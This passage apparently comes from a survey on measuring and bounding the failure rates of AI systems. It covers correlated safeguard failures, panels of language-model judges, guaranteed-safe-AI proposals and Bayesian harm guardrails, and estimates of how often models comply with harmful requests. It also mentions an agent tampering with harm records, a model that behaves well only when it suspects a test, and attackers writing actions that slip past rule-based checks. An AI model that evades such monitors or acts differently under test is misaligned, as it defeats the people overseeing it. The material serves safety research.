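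The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* applies the same reasoning to alignment, or whether an AI has the goals its developers intended. If 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If only 1% of methods work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the chance is about 2%.

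These figures apply when the developer uses the test only to keep or discard finished models. If the developer trains the model to pass the test, the post argues, the chance probably falls back to about 10%, because training would mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. This is an unproven intuition about training, and one commenter replied that it oversimplifies because both procedures change which models the developer ends up with.

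Another commenter pointed out that the methods may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the methods work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying until some model passes has only a 35% chance of ending up with an aligned one, because if no method works, the developer will still find a misaligned model that passes.

### Failures that arrive together

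Neither the union bound nor the expected number of failures shows how failures are spread over time. Copies of a language model share their weights, just as vehicles in a fleet share software, so an input that makes one fail will tend to make the others fail too. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure.

Two assistants can each handle a billion requests a day and average 1,000 failures a day, giving both an ε of one in a million, but have very different patterns of failure. If one fails independently from request to request, it will have between 900 and 1,100 failures on nearly every day. The other might have no failures on 999 days out of 1,000. On the remaining day, a shared trigger, such as a faulty update or a news event that everyone asks about, makes one request in 1,000 fail, causing a million failures. The second assistant is about 1,000 times less likely to have any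 failures on a given day, but its worst day has about 1,000 times as many failures as the first assistant's.

If the company can correct 10,000 failures a day, it can repair everything the first assistant does wrong, but 990,000 failures go uncorrected on the second assistant's bad day. This matters little if the failures are wrong train times, but much more if they are deleted records or wrong drug doses, which the 999 good days don't undo. An average lets good days offset bad ones, which makes sense only for harm that someone can repair or compensate. For irreversible harm, it is more useful to know how many failures the worst plausible day would bring and how likely such a day is to ever happen. The second assistant has a 97% chance of having such a day within ten years.

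Clustering also undermines the test. If the company sends the second assistant three million requests in one afternoon, it will almost certainly see no failures and conclude that ε is at most one in a million. That conclusion is true here, but the company would almost certainly have seen the same result even if the shared trigger made every request fail on a bad day, which would raise ε to one in 1,000. Because the requests all came from one day, they provide only one observation of how often bad days occur. To show with 95% confidence that at most one day in 1,000 is bad, the company would need about 3,000 days without failures, or more than eight years.

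### Stages that must all work

Most deployed systems have several safeguards. When each guards against a different danger, the system is safe only if all of them work, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Aviation regulators add the probabilities of an aircraft's failure conditions in much the same way.

Bensalem and colleagues work through such a case for a care robot that has to visit three rooms and bring water where residents need it. Before the robot moves, a user layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the house rules. An operational layer uses sensor data to check that the robot is within its operational domain, the conditions of use that its safety argument covers. A functional layer limits speed and force while the robot moves. The example assumes that these layers work on 95%, 90% and 92% of tasks,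 respectively. The paper gives four formulas, B1 to B4, for the chance that all three work.

| Formula | Information needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | each layer's own failure rate | 77.0% |
| B2 | also how often each pair of layers fails together (2%) | 83.0% |
| B3 | also how often all three fail together (0.4%) | 82.6% |
| B4 | how often each layer works when the earlier ones have worked | 85.7% |

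B1 is the union bound. The failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% add up to 23%, so at least 77% of tasks are safe, regardless of how the failures are related. Multiplying the three success rates gives 78.7%, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. When failures tend to coincide, more than 78.7% of tasks are safe, because the same number of failures affects fewer tasks.

B2 is an upper limit on safety, not a tighter lower limit as the paper claims. It counts a task on which all three layers fail three times as a failure and three times as an overlap. These counts cancel, so B2 treats the task as safe. B3, which is exact, gives a lower figure than B2 on the same inputs. Adding back only two of the three overlaps gives a valid lower limit of 81%.

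B4 is also exact, so it should equal B3, but it doesn't because the example's inputs contradict each other. If the user and operational layers fail together on 2% of tasks, the operational layer works on 91.6% of the plans that the user layer got right, not the 94% the paper assumes. The inputs are only illustrative, and the B4 formula is sound. B4 is useful because a developer can estimate each factor separately, by testing each layer on the cases where the earlier ones worked.

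The paper also makes the stronger claim that safe deployment of language-model agents structurally requires three layers, because the information to be checked becomes available at different times. A plan needs approval before anything happens, the state of the world is unknown until sensors measure it, and the robot's path doesn't exist until the robot moves. According to the paper, any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either neglect to check one of these or "implicitly reconstruct" the three stages inside one component.

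Because of that last clause, no design can count as a counterexample. A single program that checks the plan, then the sensors, then the motion would count as a three-layer design with hidden boundaries. The proof shows that three kinds of check need information from three different moments, which follows almost directly from how the paper defines them. It doesn't show that a bound on the whole system needs three certified parts. A developer could run the complete robot on 3,000 independent tasks and, if none failed, bound its overall failure rate at 1 in 1,000 without knowing the failure rate of any layer.

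Bensalem and colleagues concede part of this. They don't claim that single-layer certification is logically impossible, and their second proof concerns only whether an auditor can check the factors of B4 separately. The number three also comes from robots, and an agent that only edits documents has no speed or force to limit.

### Barriers that back each other up

Other safeguards are redundant, meaning that they guard against the same danger and harm occurs only if all of them fail. For these, positive correlation makes the usual calculation far too optimistic. Bensalem and colleagues write that positive correlation makes all their bounds pessimistic, which is right for stages that must all work but not for redundant safeguards.

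If the care robot's three layers all guarded against the same accident and failed independently, all three would fail on 0.04% of tasks, or 1 in 2,500. The paper's figure for a joint failure is 0.4%, ten times as high. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 5%, the failure rate of the best layer alone. A developer who knows nothing about how the failures are related can't claim a joint failure rate below 5%.

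The error grows with the number of barriers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail together, the rate is still 10%. If even 1% of one technique's failures have a cause that disables the other nine, all ten fail together at least once in 1,000 cases, which is ten million times as often as under independence. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how large the correlations are.

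Multiplying the failure limits of separate barriers appears to save a lot of testing, but it relies on the assumption that the barriers fail independently. Showing that three barriers each fail at most 1% of the time takes about 900 clean tests in total, and multiplying the three limits gives one in a million. Showing one in a million directly takes three million clean tests of the whole stack. The 900 tests provide no evidence of independence because they test each barrier separately.

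### How far language models' errors coincide

Long before language models, engineers had reason to doubt that separately written programs fail independently. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers wrote the same missile-defence program without communicating, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

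Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131 per million, when Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average would have been less than one per million. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct an error that most of the programs in the group make.

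Language models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A developer who replaces two mediocre safeguards with two excellent ones may therefore gain less than the safeguards' individual scores suggest. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

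This matters for safety testing because developers often use panels of models as graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items were ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall in the panel's accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found 3.5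 effective votes among ten other judges, and using different model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors.

The risk may be greatest when one model family does every job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if similar models write, review and test a program, a flaw in their shared blind spot can pass all three stages.

Safeguards that work in different ways can do much better. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The test set included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules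 and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Adding the rules to that judge helped more than adding the second judge because the rules missed different actions. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set missed a fifth fewer actions on its own, but panels of three judges already stopped all the extra actions it caught.

The near-match with independence doesn't justify multiplying the two checks' miss rates in general. Yang tested formally for independence and could not establish it. The rules and the judge together missed seven of the 560 actions, which gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on their combined miss rate, with 95% confidence. Because the two were tested together, this limit needs no assumption about how they are related. It applies only to actions like those in the test, however. On a collection from areas the rules were not designed for, they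 missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. The test also did not include an attacker who adapts to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write a harmful action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to block it.

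## Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Tests show little about actions unlike the tested ones, such as those an attacker invents after studying the rules. Some researchers therefore want to use an explicit description of the world to work out what an action would do before a system takes it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named this family of approaches guaranteed safe AI. They hope theory will reduce failures in AI as it did in bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

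A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification and produces either a proof of compliance or a bound on the chance of a violation. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, the specification would forbid sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier would check each sequence before the machine made it. The AI that designs the sequences can remain a black box, because its designs have no effect until the verifier approves them.

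### What the guarantee is conditional on

In the formal definition, the specification is a function ψ(π, m) that gives a value between 0 and 1 for each policy π (the rule by which the AI chooses actions) and world model m. The verifier computes or estimates this value. Because the real world is not an input, a result such as "the chance of harm is at most one in a million" means that the chance is at most one in a million if the world behaves as m describes and ψ defines harm correctly. The result also assumes that m includes every effect of the AI relevant to ψ, that the verifier has no bugs, and that the company deploys the same system that the verifier checked.

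The model doesn't have to be exact, because the definition allows m to return a set of probability distributions for what happens next instead of a single one. A traffic model might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to three metres a second, and the verifier would then have to show that the car is safe whichever way the pedestrian goes. The model doesn't need to predict the pedestrian's path, but the car drives more cautiously than it would with a better prediction.

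Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most 1 in 1,000 on each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for 100 steps is safe in the world with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For 1,000 steps, the figure is 37%. The formula holds only if the error rate stays that low whatever happened on earlier steps. Without this condition, the union bound still guarantees 90% for 100 steps but nothing for 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure can't be derived from the proof, so a developer has to estimate it by comparing the model's predictions with real events. This takes about 3,000 steps without an error and requires the same sampling assumptions as the chatbot's test.

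The paper ranks ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| | World model (0–5) | Safety specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest levels | none, or a learned black-box simulator (0–1) | none, human judges' intuitions, or plain language that a black-box AI interprets (0–2) | none, or increasingly thorough tests (0–5) |
| Middle levels | causal models that AI may help to write, which people test or fully audit (2–3) | formal rules for a few properties, logic that uses neural networks to recognise human concepts, or AI-written parts that people audit (3–5) | a search that would cover every input if it ran forever (6–7) |
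| Highest levels | models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics, or no model because the specification must hold in every possible world (4–5) | formal rules for comprehensive safety, or for everything people might want (6–7) | a limit on what a finite search has missed, or a sound bound on the failure probability, ideally with a proof that people can read (8–10) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a bound from a level 9 verifier relative to a black-box simulator is no more reliable than the simulator.

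### A bound on harm for each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that uses many theories of the world instead of a single trusted model. Before each action, the guardrail calculates an upper limit on the chance of harm under the true theory, without knowing which theory that is, and blocks the action if the limit exceeds a threshold. The limit applies to one action in one situation, unlike bounds from test samples, which apply to an average over cases.

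Each theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the guardrail multiplies every theory's weight by the probability it assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The resulting weights, called the posterior, measure how plausible each theory is given the data. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A vote could overrule that member, but always obeying the most pessimistic member would block too many actions. The guardrail therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

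When observations are i.i.d., it finds this member by multiplying each theory's weight by the chance of harm the theory predicts, and choosing the theory with the largest product. Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action:

| Theory | Predicted chance of harm | Early weight | Early product | Later weight | Later product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 60% | 0.06% | 60% | 0.06% |
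| B | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 39.9% | 0.4% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Early on, the cautious choice is C, so the limit is 20%, although the weighted average of the three predictions is only 2.4%. Once the data have counted against C, the cautious choice becomes B and the limit falls to 1%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, from some point on, this limit is never below the true chance of harm. With enough i.i.d. data, the true theory has the most weight. The cautious theory's weight multiplied by its predicted chance of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true theory. Since the cautious theory has no more weight, the chance of harm it predicts must be at least as high as the true one. The theorem does not specify how much data this takes, so a developer cannot use it to tell whether the guardrail has reached that point. If C were true, the later limit of 1% would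 be 20 times too low.

An agent's observations are not i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight, however long the agent runs. The reciprocal of that weight behaves like a share price that does not rise on average. Such a price has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If the chance were higher, someone could make money on average by buying at the start and selling at that level.

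The guardrail can therefore keep every theory with enough weight and use the highest chance of harm that any of them predicts:

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ max over kept theories of P(harm under that theory)

It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality holds for every action at every time. Taking more actions therefore doesn't increase δ, but the harm that the threshold permits still adds up.

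### When the true theory is missing

Both results require the true theory to be among those the guardrail considers, with a prior weight above zero. For the second result, the developer must also know a lower limit on that weight to choose α. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which describes the wider research programme, gives priority to theories that fit the data and are simple, for example those with short descriptions. If the prior weight halves with each extra bit of description, a true theory 100 bits long starts with a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For δ = 5%, α must then be below 4 × 10⁻³², so the guardrail keeps theories that look almost impossible.

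Data can still eliminate false theories. If the true theory gives each observation twice the probability that a rival does, about 105 observations are enough to exclude a rival that started with equal weight. But data cannot exclude a theory that makes the same predictions as the true one about everything the agent has observed and differs only about a new action. If such a theory keeps enough weight and predicts harm, the guardrail will block the action even if it is harmless.

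If the true theory is missing, the limit can be too low. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that the coin favors heads and one that it favors tails. The weights swing back and forth forever, repeatedly bringing each theory close to certainty. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% under one theory and 30% under the other, heads is the harmful outcome, and α is 1 in 20,000. Once tails lead heads by 12, the guardrail drops the 70% theory and gives a limit of 30% for heads, whose true chance is 50%. A fair coin has about an even chance of producing such a lead within 300 tosses.

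The data may also fail to distinguish harm from recorded harm. While the recording system works, a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm make the same predictions, so their relative weights do not change. If the agent tampers with the records, the new data will tend to favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering as a harm. With a small enough α, the guardrail would probably still include both theories when the agent first tried to tamper, and could block the attempt.

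### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game. The agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions, whose average rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits. Each of the 1,024 possible strings was a theory, and there were few enough of them for exact calculation. A reward above a set level made the game explode and end, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. A game lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers averaged results over 10,000 games.

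With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The i.i.d. method, whose assumptions did not hold in this game, was about as cautious as the other method with a low α. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10% per action, since 25 actions at that risk would have about a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

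The theorem covers only very cautious settings. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, δ = 5% requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1 in 1,024. In a separate run without a guardrail to block actions, the limits calculated at larger values of α held much more often than the theorem guarantees. That success rate is misleading because the successes came from less dangerous actions, where an error matters less. For actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, a large α usually gave a limit that was too low.

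### From the theorem to a working guardrail

The paper ends with six open problems. The first is to limit overcaution. Others are to calculate posteriors over realistic sets of theories and to search those theories for a cautious one quickly enough to check each action. Since a complete theory of the world would be too large to use, researchers need bounds that work with partial explanations. They also need a way to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. Finally, they have to correct for the errors of the neural networks that would estimate all these quantities.

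This last problem affects the guarantee because the theorems concern exact posteriors. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that more computing power can bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior, so safety could improve as computers do. But a developer cannot infer from convergence in the limit how large the error is for a particular network.

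Two later papers prove results about related designs. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes it risky to pursue its goal. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time. It also proves that the agent's own policy does not trigger any given simple event until a mentor has done so. The protection therefore depends on the mentors never triggering a dangerous event. The paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

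*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) concerns a system that makes predictions and withholds those that seem likely to increase harm. Its theorems limit the probability that training produces a predictor that, despite this guardrail, raises the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold people choose. The increase is measured relative to a predictor that never answers. A threshold that allowed the odds to double would permit a rise from one in a million to two in a million, but also from 1% to about 2%, so someone would still have to decide whether the baseline risk was acceptable.

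### Bounding the remaining risk of robots and vehicles

He, Jia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* for bounding the probability of failure instead of proving that a system never fails. Embodied AI systems, such as robots and self-driving cars, act physically. To prove that a car never crashes, engineers would have to cover every combination of roads, weather and other road users' behaviour, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. He, Jia and colleagues know of no case where anyone has proved this for real driving. Engineers can simplify the problem by treating everything outside a verified region as unsafe, but the resulting risk limits may be too loose to be useful.

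He and colleagues would instead prove that the residual risk, the average failure rate over a realistic distribution of scenarios, is below a threshold. Developers would lower the threshold as the system improved. To reduce the work, the researchers would use formal methods to prove that no failures occur in one region of the scenarios, and sampling to bound the risk outside it.

Suppose the threshold is 5 failures in 10 million scenarios. By the rule of three, sampling alone would take about 6 million tests without a failure at 95% confidence. If formal methods ruled out failures in 99% of scenarios, the failure rate in the remaining 1% could be as high as 5 in 100,000, and about 60,000 tests without a failure from that part would be enough.

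The full bound must also allow for three sources of error. The simulated distribution of scenarios may differ from the real one, the sample may be unrepresentative by chance, and the system may behave differently in use than in tests. More tests reduce only the second error. He and colleagues suggest bounding the first by the largest gap between the two distributions. To stay within the threshold in the example, fewer than 5 in 10 million real scenarios could be both dangerous and missing from the simulator. Showing this directly would take about 6 million real scenarios, as many as testing without a simulator. The researchers list estimating and controlling these errors among the open problems.

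### Whether anyone can build the model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs of this kind cannot give strong guarantees about the physical world. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, quotes his main objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson argues that the guarantees would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and that even a good model would need detailed data about the world's initial state. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified its software, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or rule out a defective transistor.

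A model of the world might have to cover biology that is still poorly understood. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says one proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists do not yet know what much of the RNA in humans does.

Ammann replies that a safe model can leave out most detail if it errs on the side of caution. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, rather than simulate a whole body. They would reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it assumes that scientists can reliably rule out entry for every pair. Ammann accepts that the wider screening system she proposes is beyond current capabilities.

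Dickson also writes that supporters of the approach want proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". Agustín Martínez Suñé calls this description inaccurate because the specification can itself refer to probabilities of harm, and the approach requires a quantified bound on failure. The verifier also doesn't have to produce a complete formal proof. It could instead calculate the bound using a procedure with a known rate of convergence. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues supports this reading.

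The reply corrects the description of the goal but does not show that anyone can reach it. If the model omits a way for a virus to enter a cell, a calculated risk of 1% can be as wrong as a calculated risk of zero. Including uncertainty in the model helps only with possibilities its builders allowed for. People would also have to agree on what counts as harm before anyone could calculate its probability.

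Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty because attackers can try many times, need only one success and concentrate on whatever the verifier misses. A useful bound must therefore cover the worst strategy available to them, which brings the requirement much closer to the near-certainty that Martínez Suñé says the approach does not need.

Ammann relies partly on monitoring to catch errors in the model. If observations differ from the model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. The verifier therefore only has to show that, over the next few steps, the backup could still bring the system to safety. A commenter who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal objected that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee, but the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor can check some of its conditions. Monitoring helps only if the discrepancy shows up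 before the harm and the backup can still prevent it, which is possible when a car drifts off course but not when a pathogen has already left the laboratory.

The same commenter thought it unrealistic to expect cautious models that are still precise enough to be useful, and called the approach "vaporware". Another participant replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that funded projects were under way. Ammann limits the approach to areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. With a good model of a power grid, the method could still protect the grid from an AI that nobody fully trusts.

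The signatories of the *Singapore Consensus* saw no way in 2025 to give strong assurances about frontier systems, but they also mention narrower uses of proof. Developers could prove that AI-written code, or the software that contains an AI, meets a precise specification. This work is easier now that AI systems can write long computer-checked proofs, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs and thought the main difficulty was modelling and specification. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose errors researchers can measure. It cites early results of this kind, but presents verifiable world models for general agents as a research goal.

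## Experiments that measure or forecast rare model failures

Nobody has a formal definition of safety for a chatbot, so the evidence has to come from running the model. With direct testing, setting an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate takes about three million tests without a failure. Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to learn about rare failures from far fewer runs. Most of these methods give an estimate or a forecast, not a bound, and the reduction in runs depends on assumptions that direct testing doesn't need.

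### Repeating the same request

Angell and colleagues measured how much a test can miss if it collects only one answer per prompt. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without the tricks attackers use to get around refusals. They first collected one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next word, and then 10,000 answers in which it picks words at random according to their probabilities. A separate AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

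| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repetition also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few answers per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

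The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, not the chance that any given answer is harmful. If each answer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, about 63% of requests would draw at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would produce the same 63% for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on its answers. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that the ratios between models' failure rates changed with the definition of failure.

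### Low probability estimation

Angell and colleagues needed more than three million answers per model for this experiment, and 10,000 answers to one request would still miss a one-in-a-million failure 99% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had already named this problem low probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model produces a precisely defined output when that output is too rare for random sampling to measure. Much of the later research builds on this work, which Wu and Hilton did at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

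One of the approaches they tested was importance sampling, an old statistical method. It draws cases from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the alteration:

P(failure) = average over x drawn from q of [ p(x) / q(x) ] · h(x)

Here p(x) is the real probability of case x, q(x) is its probability under the altered distribution, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 1,000 altered samples are failures, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the real distribution. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need 10,000 cases on average to find one such failure.

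The other approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the probability of a failure without needing to find one. It records a network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the rare output. One version splits the activity into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can pair every first part with every second part and turn 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

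Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling and activation extrapolation on language models with one, two or four layers. They used several kinds of random strings as inputs and estimated the probability of particular next tokens (words or pieces of words). The true probabilities, which they measured by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With only 65,536 runs, both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better of the two.

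The Alignment Research Center remained interested in methods that don't depend on finding a failure. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) considers an AI that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system might mistake a test for real use, but too rarely for testers to catch it. An estimate of how often it would do so could still distinguish it from a harmless system.

The essay describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when 20 internal features are active at once. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are active is 10⁻⁴⁰. This figure is far too low if the features share a cause, just as multiplying the failure rates of redundant safeguards gives too low a figure when they can fail for the same reason.

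The essay concedes that the Center's methods had not beaten importance sampling, that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, and that an estimate for one distribution of inputs may reveal little about the inputs a system receives in use. It expresses hope for estimates good enough to detect deliberate harm, even if they are inaccurate for accidents.

### Sampling from a less safe model

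Wu and Hilton varied the inputs, while Angell and colleagues kept the request fixed and applied importance sampling to the model's random answers. They sampled from a version of the same model that they had altered internally to refuse less often. Because they could calculate each answer's probability under both versions, they could correct exactly for the difference between them.

Their estimates from 1,000 of the substitute's answers generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. They also measured how often two models flattered users or made up facts in reply to leading but harmless questions, and 500 answers were enough for this. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

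The direct counts can confirm this only for fairly common failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 answers, so its count is very uncertain. The comparison also left out requests with a direct count of zero. For one request to Phi-4, the method gave a harm probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct counting.

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each while keeping the meaning. For the same Phi-4 request, the estimate for the riskiest rewording was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. Direct sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers at roughly the estimated rates. A low estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the risk when the next user words the same request differently.

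The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors often lack. The experiments also covered only single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Failures that the substitute misses

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the substitute can produce every failure that the real model can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by blending the real model into it at each step of an answer. But the substitute may still produce some failures far too rarely for them to appear in a sample. If the real model has half the weight at each step, the substitute can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the real model to produce a given 100-token answer.

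Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, split evenly between two kinds of failure. The substitute often produces the first kind but produces the second only once in a million answers. In 99.9% of experiments with 1,000 answers, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the other 0.1%, the correction for a single occurrence is so large that the estimate jumps to about 5%. The estimates average to exactly the true rate over all experiments, but a developer runs only one and will almost always get the low estimate.

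Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measured its effect on models trained to write secure code, counting insecure code as a failure. For each test, they calculated the share of the real model's failures that also appeared among the substitute's.

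In one test that share was zero. The real model had failed about 1.2 times in 10,000, but two versions of importance sampling produced estimates that were only 1.3% and 1.6% of that rate. Their 95% intervals didn't reveal the error, because even the upper ends were below 3% of the true rate. When the share was at least 90%, all the estimates were within a factor of 1.6 of the direct count. But a developer can measure the share only by collecting real failures, which is the work that importance sampling is supposed to avoid.

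A better substitute can reduce this risk but can't eliminate it, because probabilities add up to 1 and making some answers more likely makes others less likely. If the real model's failures are among the answers the substitute makes less likely, sampling from it finds them more slowly than ordinary testing does. An upper bound that holds wherever the failures lie therefore still requires about 3/ε samples with no failures. The 10- to 20-fold saving comes from correctly guessing what the failures look like.

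### Extending a trend between two models

Pernice and Aranguri avoid reweighting in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026). They blend a model's word probabilities with those of a less safe version and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Where the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls in a roughly straight line as the blend approaches the original model. They fit a line to the blends that comply often enough to measure, then extend it to estimate the original model's rate.

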